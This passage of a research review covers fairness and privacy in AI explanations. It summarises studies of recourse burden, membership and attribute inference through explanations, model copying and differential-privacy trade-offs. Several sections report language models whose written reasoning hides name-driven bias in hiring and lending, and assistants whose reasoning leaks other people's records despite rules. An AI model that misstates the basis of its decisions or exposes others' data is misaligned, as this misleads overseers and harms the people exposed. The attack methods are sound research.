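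Across all their measures, Dai and colleagues found significant differences in 30 of 162 tests, or 18.5 per cent. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Most of the fidelity and stability differences were in neural networks, which fits the idea that simple explanations work less well for complicated models.

The two studies got different results for SHAP, a widely used tool for estimating Shapley values, because they measured different things. Balagopalan and colleagues found no fidelity gaps when SHAP used every input, but Dai and colleagues found disparities in eight of their 27 tests of it. SHAP scores always reproduce the model's output when added up but, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, they don't necessarily show what happens when the inputs change.

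Later work has found large gaps between groups' explanations in some settings and very small ones in others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) measured how sensitive explanations of language models were to small changes. Sensitivity differed considerably between genders in 85 per cent of runs on one group of data sets, but in fewer than half on two others. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) studied a model that detects diabetic eye disease in images. The share of cases it detected varied by 23 per cent between ethnic groups, yet the maps of which parts of the image mattered were very similar. That comparison covered only images the model had classified correctly. A doctor could not tell from such maps that the model misses more disease in some groups.

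### Advice that costs one group more

A counterfactual explanation can describe the model perfectly and still be unfair, because one group may have to change more than another to be approved. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019) measured the change a refused applicant would need as the distance to the nearest point that the model would approve. It proposed training models so that the average distance among refused applicants is nearly equal in both groups.

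Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, object that this average does not account for how many people need recourse. The bank in the earlier example approved 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from the other. If everyone it refused needs to earn £5,000 more, the average cost of recourse among those refused is the same in both groups. Averaged over all applicants, it is £2,000 in the first group and £3,000 in the second.

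They also define a "social burden", which counts only people who deserved approval:

burden = average cost for deserving people who were refused × share of deserving people who were refused

Equal opportunity makes the second factor equal across groups but does not constrain the first. In one experiment on the Adult dataset, Barrainkua and colleagues adjusted a model's outputs to give men and women equal opportunity, and the burden on the worse-off group rose from 6.4 to 13.0 units of distance. But the adjusted model equalized opportunity by approving almost nobody, so the result may not apply to less drastic adjustments. Their own training method, which gives more weight to deserving people who would have to change more to be approved, reduced the burden to 4.2 with no loss of accuracy.

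In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) generated 3,357 counterfactuals for three types of model on the Adult data set and four credit data sets. They measured how much more the details of applicants from the disadvantaged group had to change than those of other applicants to get a favourable decision. Giving under-represented outcomes more weight in training made several models' predictions fairer, but increased this gap from 0.0076 to 0.0121 on average, with both figures small on a scale from 0 to 1.

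The method used to find counterfactuals also affected the results. Choosing the most similar real applicant whom the model approved put a significantly greater burden on the disadvantaged group, while constructing new profiles produced almost no gap in distance between the groups. The type of model made no significant difference.

Cavus and Yardimci recommend a form of resampling that duplicates or removes the records of people near the model's cut-off, but their evidence for it is mixed. This resampling had the smallest gaps in how many inputs people had to change and how far the new profile cleared the cut-off, but the differences between training methods on these measures were not statistically significant. On Adult, it brought a linear model's approval rates for men and women close together but made the model 77 per cent more likely to identify a high-earning woman than a high-earning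 man.

The disadvantaged group does not always face the longer distance. In *FACEGroup* (2024), the group that did varied among six data sets. Distance also may not measure effort. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of two applicants, one told to earn $500 more a month and the other to stay in steady employment for another 24 months. The second requirement may be much harder for someone in insecure work, even if a formula treats the two as equal.

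### Written reasoning that omits bias

Language models can explain decisions in ordinary prose, including decisions made by other models. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested such explanations and found two kinds of disparity. Certain input values triggered factual errors, and those values are more common in some groups. What the explanations covered and how positive they sounded depended mainly on whether the language model was given a person's group and which group it was.

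A language model can also write out its reasoning and then make the decision itself. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this reasoning reveals bias in hiring. They gave models real résumés, changing only the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

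Karvonen and Marks found that the models showed little bias with simple prompts. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it came back when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

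Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning, either by searching for keywords or by having another language model review it. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Changing the name changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge this in any of them. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the decisions depended on qualifications.

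They had more success with editing the models' internal representations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers define. Karvonen and Marks found this direction by subtracting the average representation of text about one group from that of text about the other. They then moved every representation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. If the averages were 6 and 2, for example, every résumé would be set to 4. In symbols, with v for the representation, u for the direction (of length one) and b for the midpoint,

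v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This brought the gaps in four open models below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below one. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model do not have. It also may not work for every task. *DSO* (2025) found that existing methods of steering models internally had limited success in equalising outcomes when models made judgments about people in images.

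Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, extended the search to seven models and three tasks: hiring, lending and university admissions. Their automated system proposes attributes that might matter, adds or removes each one in hundreds or thousands of applications, and tests whether decisions shift. It reports a hidden bias if the shift is significant and the model cites the attribute in no more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. When they tested the system on a model they had told to be biased, the system found 85 per cent of the biases they had told the model to conceal.

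Every model had at least one hidden bias. The hidden biases in hiring were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. Across the tasks, hidden gender biases favoured women and hidden racial biases favoured minorities. In lending, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. Two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, a bias that an auditor with a standard list of protected groups would not have thought to test for. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models and sometimes called them irrelevant, but Arcuschin and colleagues note that mentioning a factor does not remove its influence.

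The direction of bias depends on the task and the model. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The estimates were 1 to 2.8 per cent higher on average for the male versions. The versions also differed in wording, since they described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between model generations, so an audit of one model may not apply to its successor.

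The evidence is also mixed on whether asking models for reasons reduces bias. Asking for reasons removed the racial gap in one of the settings Karvonen and Marks tried, but Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that it may amplify bias when models screen anonymised résumés. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) classified more than 27,000 pieces of reasoning about gender and found them equally coherent whether or not the answer was biased. Many biased answers followed reasoning with no openly biased statement.

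### From test results to real decisions

Some measured biases come from the test itself. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined 41,717 comparisons in which a language model had to choose between two candidates. In the standard format, one group appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the other's rate, but this gap came from the order of the options and the lack of a way to decline.

Even a sound test covers only part of a decision. Arcuschin and colleagues used invented loan applications, and Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. A recruiter might overrule the model, so a 12-point gap in its recommendations could lead to a larger or smaller gap in interviews. Tests of recourse don't measure whether an applicant can follow the advice or whether the bank will still use the same model when she reapplies.

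Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer to estimate how unequal explanations affect decisions. They assumed that the officer decides correctly less often when an explanation is wrong, and took the probabilities from experiments on a different task. On these assumptions, fidelity gaps would cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants a year. The researchers say that only studies with real users can confirm such an effect.

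## Tests of what explanations leak about people's data

Researchers test whether explanations expose personal data by acting as attackers. They train a model, request explanations and try to learn something the model's owner meant to keep secret. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday compared 25 such studies in September 2026. Thirteen studies tried to copy a model, nine tried to work out whose records were in its training data, and four tried to recover a person's details, with one study counted twice.

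### How much the explanation adds

An attacker who succeeds with an explanation might also have succeeded without one, because a model's predictions leak information too. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define marginal leakage as the difference that the explanation makes:

marginal leakage = M(prediction, explanation, K, Q) − M(prediction, K, Q)

M measures the attacker's success, K is what the attacker already knows and Q is the number of queries allowed. Everything except the explanation has to stay the same. Ezzeddine and colleagues made this comparison with recordings of brain activity. With counterfactuals, their attacker's accuracy in telling training records from other records rose from 58 per cent to 77 per cent, a marginal leakage of 19 percentage points.

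Many studies change several things at once. Liu and colleagues combined explanations with a new way of querying image classifiers. Their attack did much better than earlier ones, but so did a version of it that used no explanations.

The risk also depends on how an explanation reaches the attacker. Oksuz and colleagues found five ways:

| Route | What happens | Example at Ana's bank |
|---|---|---|
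| Released by the target | The service explains its answer to the attacker's own query | An attacker applies for a loan and receives reasons |
| Derived by the attacker | The attacker works out an explanation from the model's answers | An attacker submits many slightly different applications and compares the decisions |
| Secondary disclosure | Someone shares, intercepts or steals another person's explanation | Ana posts her refusal letter online |
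| Privileged access | An insider uses information from training or debugging | An employee measures how strongly Beth's record influenced the model |
| Released global artefact | The owner publishes a simplified version of the whole model | The bank publishes a short set of rules that approximates its model |

If the bank stopped giving reasons, an attacker could still compare its decisions on similar applications. Letters that customers had already received would also remain in circulation.

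### Signs that a record was in the training data

Attributions can reveal whether a record was used to train a model, because a model often behaves differently on its training data. Training tends to push the dividing line between outcomes, such as approval and refusal, away from the training records. If the bank trained its model on Beth's record, small changes to her details may barely affect the output, so an attribution that measures sensitivity to such changes gives her inputs low scores. A new applicant is more likely to fall near the line, where small changes affect the output more and the scores are larger and more uneven.

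Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an attacker could use a model's explanations to infer which records it was trained on, an attack called membership inference. They trained neural networks on six data sets and explained the outputs with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. Their attacker calculated how much the scores within each explanation varied, and guessed that records with little variation came from the training data. Half of all the records tested came from the training data, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

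The attacker did better than guessing on shopping histories with 600 inputs and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170. The models had partly memorised these data. The Texas model classified 98 per cent of its training records correctly but only 52 per cent of new ones. On the Adult census data and a set of diabetic patients, the models did about as well on new records as on training records, and the attack failed. It also failed on two sets of images, even though the models had memorised many of them, because the variation in scores differed so much from one image to the next.

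Shokri and colleagues found no leakage from LIME, or from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an input. Their evidence on LIME is limited because the method is slow, so they tested it only on models trained on 1,000 records. In that setting, gradients did not leak on the shopping data either. They suspect that both methods leak little because they query the model on unrealistic inputs. If so, the extra privacy comes with less accurate explanations.

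Explanations added nothing when the attacker also knew the size of the model's error on each record. Calculating that error requires the correct outcome, which an attacker may not have, but the model's confidence in each possible answer was nearly as useful. Gradients are therefore most likely to help an attacker when a company gives only a yes or no and an explanation.

### Distance to a counterfactual

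If training pushes the dividing line away from Beth's record, the nearest profile that the bank would approve should also be further from her record. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) tested whether this distance reveals that a person's record was in the training data. The tests used three data sets and three ways of generating counterfactuals, and the attacker saw only one counterfactual per person. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker also trains models on other data to learn what distances to expect for people outside the training data.

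The attack worked best on HELOC, a data set about home equity loans, where it reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.679. This means that, given one random record from the training data and one from outside it, the attacker would pick out the training record 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also measured what share of the training data the attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of people who were not in it. The attacker identified 5.13 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. This measure matters because an attacker who is nearly certain about a few people can harm them, even if the attacker's average accuracy is poor.

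The likelihood that such an accusation is correct depends on what proportion of the suspects were in the training data. In the experiment half of them were, so about 84 per cent of the accusations would be correct. If an attacker instead checked 20 million people, of whom 200,000 were in the bank's data, the attacker would correctly identify 10,260 people and wrongly accuse 198,000 at the same rates, so only about 5 per cent of the accusations would be correct. The attack is therefore a greater danger to Beth if someone already has reason to suspect that she is in the data.

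On the Adult data and a data set of diabetic patients, the results were close to chance, with AUCs between 0.497 and 0.510. In tests on artificial data, leakage grew with the number of inputs. Larger models leaked more with 150 inputs, but not with 50. The three real data sets all had fewer than 50 inputs.

The attacker also needs to know how the bank generates its counterfactuals. The best result came from a method that uses a generative model to produce realistic profiles. With that method, the training records were closer to their counterfactuals rather than further away. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that generative models tend to produce profiles similar to the data they learned from. They assume the attacker knows every detail of how the bank trains and explains its model, and can obtain data from the same population. The attacker must also already have Beth's details, and learns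 only whether the bank used them for training.

### Past cases and the people they expose

Explanations that show training records, such as Beth's case, leak far more. Shokri and colleagues examined a method that explains a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. A training record often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same record. An attacker can therefore submit Beth's details, and if her record comes back, that proves it was in the training data.

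When each explanation contained five records, this simple test exposed 21 per cent of the training records in samples of 2,000 people from Adult and 63 per cent in samples of 2,000 hospital patients. Shokri and colleagues also designed an attack that works without prior knowledge of anyone's record by choosing each query to avoid records already revealed. It recovered 1,790 of 1,800 records from a set of dog and fish images, but fewer than 5 per cent from the Adult and hospital samples.

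The simple test exposed some people more than others. The table shows how many records it revealed in selected groups, again with five records in each explanation.

| Data set | Group | Share of data | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Everyone | 100% | 63% |
| Hospital | Children under 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Hospital | Asian American | 0.6% | 70% |
| Hospital | African American | 19% | 66% |
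| Hospital | Caucasian | 75% | 62% |
| Adult | Everyone | 100% | 21% |
| Adult | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 40% |
| Adult | White | 86% | 21% |
| Adult | Black | 10% | 16% |
| Adult | Aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |

Unusual people are more exposed because a model can learn less about them from others and depends more on their own records. People in a small group are not always unusual in this way. Hardly anyone under 20 in the Adult data earned more than $50,000, so the model could predict a young person's income without relying on any one record. Shokri and colleagues give a similar reason for the low figure for Black people, who were less likely than average to have high incomes.

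Some of these figures come from very few people. A group that makes up 0.2 per cent of the data has about four members in a sample of 2,000, and Shokri and colleagues drew ten samples. The differences between ethnic groups in the hospital data are mostly a few percentage points. But Oksuz and colleagues note that other membership studies have also found more leakage from outliers and from records that are hard to predict. An average can hide this, so they recommend reporting how leakage varies between records.

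Unequal exposure makes leakage a matter of fairness as well as privacy. Explanations are supposed to help protect minorities from biased decisions, yet they may reveal more about minorities than about others. The bank could withhold unusual customers' records, but applicants who resemble those customers might then get worse explanations. Shokri and colleagues warn that minorities may have to accept either more exposure or less useful explanations.

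### Recovering an applicant's details

The simple algebra that recovers Ana's income from her explanation applies to linear models. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tested attacks on neural networks and other complex models, using explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. One attacker submitted records from a similar population and collected their Shapley values. The attacker then trained a second model to predict the inputs from these values and applied it to another person's explanation.

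Across six real data sets, 100 queries were enough to estimate people's inputs with an average error of about 10 per cent of each input's range. For a neural network on Google's service, tested with the Adult data, the average error was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be £7,700 for an income between £0 and £100,000. The same attack on LIME explanations had an error of 0.188, hardly better than the 0.193 from copying the details of randomly chosen people. Luo and colleagues attribute the larger error to LIME's less stable relationship between inputs and scores.

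The attack recovered the inputs that most influenced the model's output more accurately than the others. Applicants also most need to know about these inputs, so it is hard to remove the leak without removing the useful part of the explanation.

Luo and colleagues did not compare this attacker with one who sees only predictions, so their figures do not measure how much the Shapley values leak beyond what the predictions do. Random copying is also a weak comparison, because always guessing the middle value would have a smaller error. But that error would still be at least half the error of random copying, or about 0.097. The attacker's error was lower than this, so the Shapley values must have revealed something about individuals.

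The researchers used real commercial services, but they trained the models themselves on public data. A real attacker would also need to obtain Ana's explanation. Luo and colleagues suggest that a company might send explanations to an outside firm for analysis, or that customers might share them on social media, because neither would consider them sensitive. Some explanation tools display a person's inputs next to the scores, so anyone who obtained such a report could read the inputs directly.

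An explanation may also reveal characteristics that an applicant did not disclose. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained an attacker to infer race and sex from four kinds of attribution. The model used these attributes in one test but not in the other. They measured success with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the attacker finds most members of a group and is usually right about those it identifies. The table gives the results for race, with ranges across the four kinds of attribution.

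| Data set | Race used: from explanations | Race used: from predictions | Race withheld: from explanations | Race withheld: from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.95–0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.64 |
| Credit | 0.80–0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.81 |
| Law school | 0.93–0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.96 |

When the COMPAS model used race, its explanations revealed race almost perfectly, and much better than its predictions did. When race was withheld from the model, an attacker could still infer it, because other inputs can act as proxies, but explanations were hardly more useful for this than predictions, and the results for sex were similar. Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations are the stronger means of attack. Their figures support this for some models that use the sensitive attribute, but show that explanations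 leak little more than predictions when a model does not use it.

High F1 scores can also mislead when one group is much larger than the other. If 70 per cent of people belong to one group, an attacker who assigns everyone to it gets an F1 score of 0.82 without learning anything about any individual.

### Copying the model

About half of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed concern copying a model, which explanations can make much easier. The gradients of a linear model are its weights, so one gradient reveals them all. For a more complicated model that recognises handwritten digits, Milli and colleagues built a copy with 95 per cent accuracy from 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the model's answers. Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals, which show where a model's decision changes, and after 1,000 queries their copy agreed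 with a model trained on the Adult data about 93 per cent of the time.

This mainly breaches the bank's confidentiality, because the copy reveals how the bank makes decisions. The copy need not reveal anything about Ana or Beth, but it can threaten their privacy indirectly, because an attacker can use it to prepare an attack on personal data.

### Personal data in written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning can expose personal data by repeating it there. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models as personal assistants. They gave the models invented user profiles with 26 details each, such as age and health conditions, and asked whether to share a particular detail in situations such as booking a restaurant. They also told the models to write placeholders instead of private details in their reasoning.

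The eight models designed to reason before answering almost never followed that instruction. Their reasoning contained private data in 19 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and a placeholder in 5 per cent at most. When Green and colleagues made three of these models reason six times as long, the share of answers that kept private details out rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning that included at least one private detail rose by about 12 points. Two of the three models also less often shared details that the task required.

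Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, found a similar problem in newer models that held other people's data. The experiment simulated assistants for organisations such as hospitals and insurers. Each assistant had the records of three invented people and a rule that users could see only their own records. In the four model families that can reason before answering, between 3 and 49 per cent of complete replies exposed someone else's data in the reasoning but not in the answer. These cases show marginal leakage directly, because someone who read only the answer would not have seen the data.

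Reasoning can reduce leaks in a model's answers while increasing total leakage. When Otroshi Shahreza turned on reasoning in the model Qwen3 8B, the share of answers that leaked fell from 55 to 42 per cent, but 65 per cent of replies leaked in either the answer or the reasoning. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports a similar pattern in AI agents that use several tools. Reasoning reduced leaks in their final answers by eight percentage points, but some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the reasoning.

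*Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning increased leakage by an amount that depended heavily on the model and on how much reasoning it could do. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that, in conversations between AI agents, the reasoning versions of Qwen models leaked more than the ordinary ones. But both versions of one small Qwen model were among those that leaked most, so reasoning was not the only cause.

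Evidence is mixed on whether instructing models to protect personal data reduces leaks. Otroshi Shahreza told models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning and found no significant reduction in leaks that appeared only in that reasoning. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* that instructions substantially reduced leakage in the most capable models, but weaker models needed further training.

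Exploiting these leaks takes much less skill than carrying out the statistical attacks on training data. In Otroshi Shahreza's experiment, the attacker was an ordinary user who knew another person's name and typed one or two sentences. The user would see the leaked data only if the company displayed the model's reasoning, but hiding the reasoning may not prevent the leak. Green and colleagues found that models sometimes repeated their reasoning in the answer, and that malicious instructions in the input could make them reveal it.

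Both experiments used invented records. The only safeguard in Otroshi Shahreza's experiment was the written rule. A hospital could instead give the model only the logged-in patient's record, so the prompt would contain no other patient's data for the model to repeat.

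## Tests of privacy and fairness measures applied together with explanations

A bank can try to prevent leaks by adding noise to its model or explanations, and to treat groups more equally by constraining what the model learns. Researchers have tested how each measure affects the other goals.

### Noise in explanations

A private method hides one person's record by adding noise in proportion to how much that record could change the result, so small groups need more noise. Suppose the bank publishes a group's average income, with incomes capped at £100,000. Replacing one person shifts the average by at most £10 in a group of 10,000, but by up to £2,000 in a group of 50. At ε = 1, the standard method adds noise typically as large as that maximum shift. An auditor looking for a £1,000 difference could find it in the large group but not in the small one.

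Patel and colleagues apply the same principle to feature attributions. Their method looks for a simple linear model that matches the real model's outputs on a set of reference records, and uses its weights as the explanation:

1. Start with any set of weights.
2. Calculate how to change the weights so that they fit the reference records better, giving most importance to records close to the applicant's.
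3. Add random noise to that change and apply it.
4. Shrink the weights if they exceed a fixed overall size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and release the final weights.

Because the method limits the influence of each record, replacing one of m records can alter the result of step 2 by no more than a constant divided by m. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the noise needed in each of T rounds is

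σ ∝ √T / (mε)

This noise is the same for every applicant, so it is larger relative to the useful information when fewer reference customers resemble the applicant. If 10,000 reference customers resemble Ana and only 100 resemble another applicant, the noise is about 100 times larger for the second applicant relative to what their neighbours contribute.

Patel and colleagues used US census data to test the effect of density. Explanations for people spread across several clusters used more of the privacy budget (the total ε that the bank allows itself) than explanations for people in the densest cluster. This is probably because the method can reuse an earlier explanation for a very similar person without using more of the budget, and people in a dense cluster have more such neighbours. The experiment grouped people by similarity and not by race or sex, so it does not establish that minorities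 get worse explanations. But Ferry and colleagues point out that sparse regions often correspond to under-represented groups. They also describe a study in which the noise needed for private explanations made it harder to find inputs that acted as proxies for membership of a minority, so a bank that protects minority customers' records in this way may also hide evidence of discrimination against them.

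With enough data, private explanations can be good. At ε = 0.1 per explanation, Patel and colleagues' method and LIME agreed on an average of 3.9 of the five most influential words in a film review. But the test used about 8.8 million reviews. A lender with 8,800 customers would need 1,000 times as much noise for the same ε, according to the formula above.

### Explanations of privately trained models

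The bank can instead add noise while training the model. Explanations of such a model cannot weaken the privacy guarantee for its training records, as the proof about post-processing showed, but the explanations may be less useful. Patel and colleagues trained models this way to classify film reviews and facial expressions, then compared the models' explanations with those of models trained without noise.

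| Privacy in training | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 52% | 51% |
| ε = 2 | 74% | 62% |
| ε = 10 | 81% | 80% |
| None | 83.6% | 84.3% |

The explanations changed most at ε = 0.5. For one face that every model wrongly classified as happy, the most private model's influential pixels were scattered at random, while those of the less private models included the area around the lips. Patel and colleagues also found that their explanations matched the most private model less closely than they matched the others, so the explanations themselves had become worse. The scattered pixels alone would not have shown this, because a random-looking explanation may accurately describe a model that is guessing.

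Other researchers have found similar drawbacks. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, cite work in which private training visibly degraded explanations of neural networks. Oksuz and colleagues report that when Liu and colleagues applied private training to image classifiers, it reduced membership leakage but could substantially damage accuracy and explanations.

### Private training and accuracy for different groups

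The usual method of private training caps how far each record can push the model's weights, then adds noise. The cap can weaken a minority's influence. Suppose the records of 95 majority customers each push a weight up by 1, while those of five minority customers, whose outcomes the model predicts badly, each push it down by 10. The minority accounts for 50 of the 145 units of push. A cap of 1 on every push reduces the minority's share to five of 100 units.

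Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov tested private training on images and text. According to Ferry and colleagues' summary of the study, it reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups, such as darker-skinned people in facial recognition, and most for the groups whose accuracy was already lowest. Later work found smaller disparities with another private method, in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer. There is also a proof that the effect of privacy on group fairness shrinks as the training set grows.

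Recent results vary more. Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRPLAI*, measured the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions as they relaxed privacy from ε = 0.1 to ε = 10. The gap fell from 24 percentage points to 7 on COMPAS, a set of US criminal justice records, but stayed between 16 and 22 points on the Adult data.

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, split each data set by group and true outcome to see, for example, what happened to deserving people in each group. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced an ordinary random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with a private one.

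| Data set | Favourable outcome, disadvantaged group | Favourable outcome, advantaged group | Unfavourable outcome, disadvantaged group | Unfavourable outcome, advantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, by age | −39.7 | −35.0 | +4.1 | +1.6 |
| COMPAS, by race | −29.9 | −36.7 | +12.8 | +13.9 |
| Medical survey, by race | −25.4 | −33.1 | +2.3 | +5.2 |
| Artificial data | +2.0 | +1.6 | −25.5 | −0.8 |

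On the three real data sets, the private models gave fewer favourable answers in all four subgroups, so they were wrong more often about people who deserved a favourable answer and right more often about everyone else. At a bank, this would mean refusing many good borrowers from both groups. Suleymanov and colleagues found that private training often narrowed the gaps between groups, but mainly because accuracy fell in all groups.

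The artificial data did show the expected harm to a small group. The subgroup that lost 25.5 points contained only about 50 of the 2,500 people. It was also the only subgroup in the table for which the attacker's success at membership inference stayed more than two points above guessing after private training. Suleymanov and colleagues found a similar pattern on COMPAS when they combined fairness methods with private training at ε = 3 and ε = 5. One under-represented subgroup lost up to 49 points of accuracy, yet its membership risk stayed more than two points above guessing in nine of the ten combinations.

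### Privacy measures that reduce unfairness

Privacy can also improve fairness, depending on where the bank adds the noise. In local differential privacy, people randomise their own data before handing it over. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, study what happens when only a sensitive attribute, such as race, is randomised in this way. In the simplest version, a person with two possible answers gives the true one with probability

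e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, the probability that a person's reported group is their true one is 73 per cent. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60 per cent of one would repay a loan compared with 40 per cent of the other. About 73 per cent of the people who report belonging to the first group really do, so the repayment rate among them is 0.73 × 60 + 0.27 × 40, or about 55 per cent. The rate for the other reported group is about 45 per cent. The gap in the data shrinks from 20 points to about nine, which makes group membership less useful for predicting repayment in a model trained on these reports.

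Ghoukasian and Asoodeh derived the randomisation that shrinks this gap most while keeping the reports useful. They also proved that fairer data lead to fairer decisions for models that no other model can beat on accuracy or equality without doing worse on the other. In their experiments, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained without privacy. But the privacy guarantee covers only the sensitive attribute, so it would not protect Beth's income or debts, and the model could still use postcode as a proxy. Earlier work they cite identified conditions under which the simple version makes unfairness worse.

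Randomness can also help when a bank has a fixed number of loans to give. Ferry and colleagues describe a private selection method that gives applicants with higher scores a better chance without guaranteeing them a loan. Suppose an applicant's chance is proportional to e^(score/10), and two applicants with 80 and 78 points compete for the last loan. The first has a 55 per cent chance and the second 45 per cent, whereas a strict ranking would always choose the first. If the model slightly underrates good borrowers from one group, the method still gives them a chance of a loan. Under certain conditions on the groups, it can make selection perfectly fair by the standard of equal opportunity, although some applicants with higher scores will lose out by chance.

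Fairness constraints can make a model easier to explain. Ferry and colleagues cite evidence that these constraints can discourage overfitting, where a model learns accidental details of its training data, and so produce simpler models. This is consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof that simplification reduces fairness, because they compared simple models with the best possible alternatives, whereas a model trained on limited data may contain complexity that has no benefit. Less overfitting should also reduce membership leakage, but fairness constraints do not always have that effect.

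### Fairness constraints and membership leakage

A model may have to learn more from each member of a small group to be as accurate for that group as for a large one. Chang and Shokri tested whether this makes it easier to identify those members as part of the training data. They found, as Ferry and colleagues report, that fairness constraints raised the success of membership inference most for the disadvantaged groups the constraints were meant to help. The increase was larger when the original model was more unfair, because there was more unfairness to correct.

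Suleymanov and colleagues explain mathematically why small groups are exposed. Under simplifying assumptions, removing one person's record changes the model's output for that person by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of the person's group. Other things being equal, the change is 100 times larger in a group of 100 than in a group of 10,000, which makes it much easier to detect whether the person's record was in the training data.

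They then tested five fairness methods on ten versions of six real data sets and one artificial one. The methods did not consistently raise or lower membership risk:

- Exponentiated gradient reduction, which builds a fairness constraint into training, produced the largest reductions in risk for random forests but did poorly for single decision trees and neural networks.
- Reweighing, which gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome, slightly reduced the risk for the simpler models.
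- Altering the inputs to weaken their link with the sensitive attribute sometimes raised the risk and sometimes lowered it.
- Adding artificial records worked well on some data sets but not on others.
- Adjusting the finished model's predictions for each group brought the risk close to guessing, but reduced accuracy unpredictably for some subgroups.

Chang and Shokri's result therefore holds for only some combinations of model and method. Small subgroups remained the most exposed with every method Suleymanov and colleagues used. Overall accuracy stayed within 1 to 3 per cent of the original, but accuracy for individual subgroups changed by as much as 33 per cent, so a bank that checked only the overall figure would have missed the change.

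Publishing information about a model's fairness creates a privacy risk. Ferry and colleagues cite attacks that used such information to help reconstruct the sensitive attributes of people in the training data. None of the attackers in these experiments received an explanation of an individual decision, so the results do not show whether fairness constraints make explanations leak more private information.

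### Defences and what they protect

*DeepLeak* tests altering the scores before releasing them, an alternative to private training that takes less computation. The method clips extreme scores, sets weak ones to zero and adds random noise. Ana's scores were −10 for income, −6 for debt and −4 for her time in the job. Clipping at −8 and zeroing scores smaller than 5 in size gives −8, −6 and 0, and a little noise might turn these into −7.7, −6.2 and 0.1. Income still counts most against her, but the scores no longer add up to the 20 points that separate her from the average applicant, and she can't tell that her short time in the job counted against her.

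*DeepLeak* searches for settings that make adjustable explanation methods reveal less about which records a model was trained on. It measures this leakage as the share of training records that an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of other records. Across 15 methods and three sets of images, changing the settings reduced leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while usefulness fell by an average of at most 3.3 per cent.

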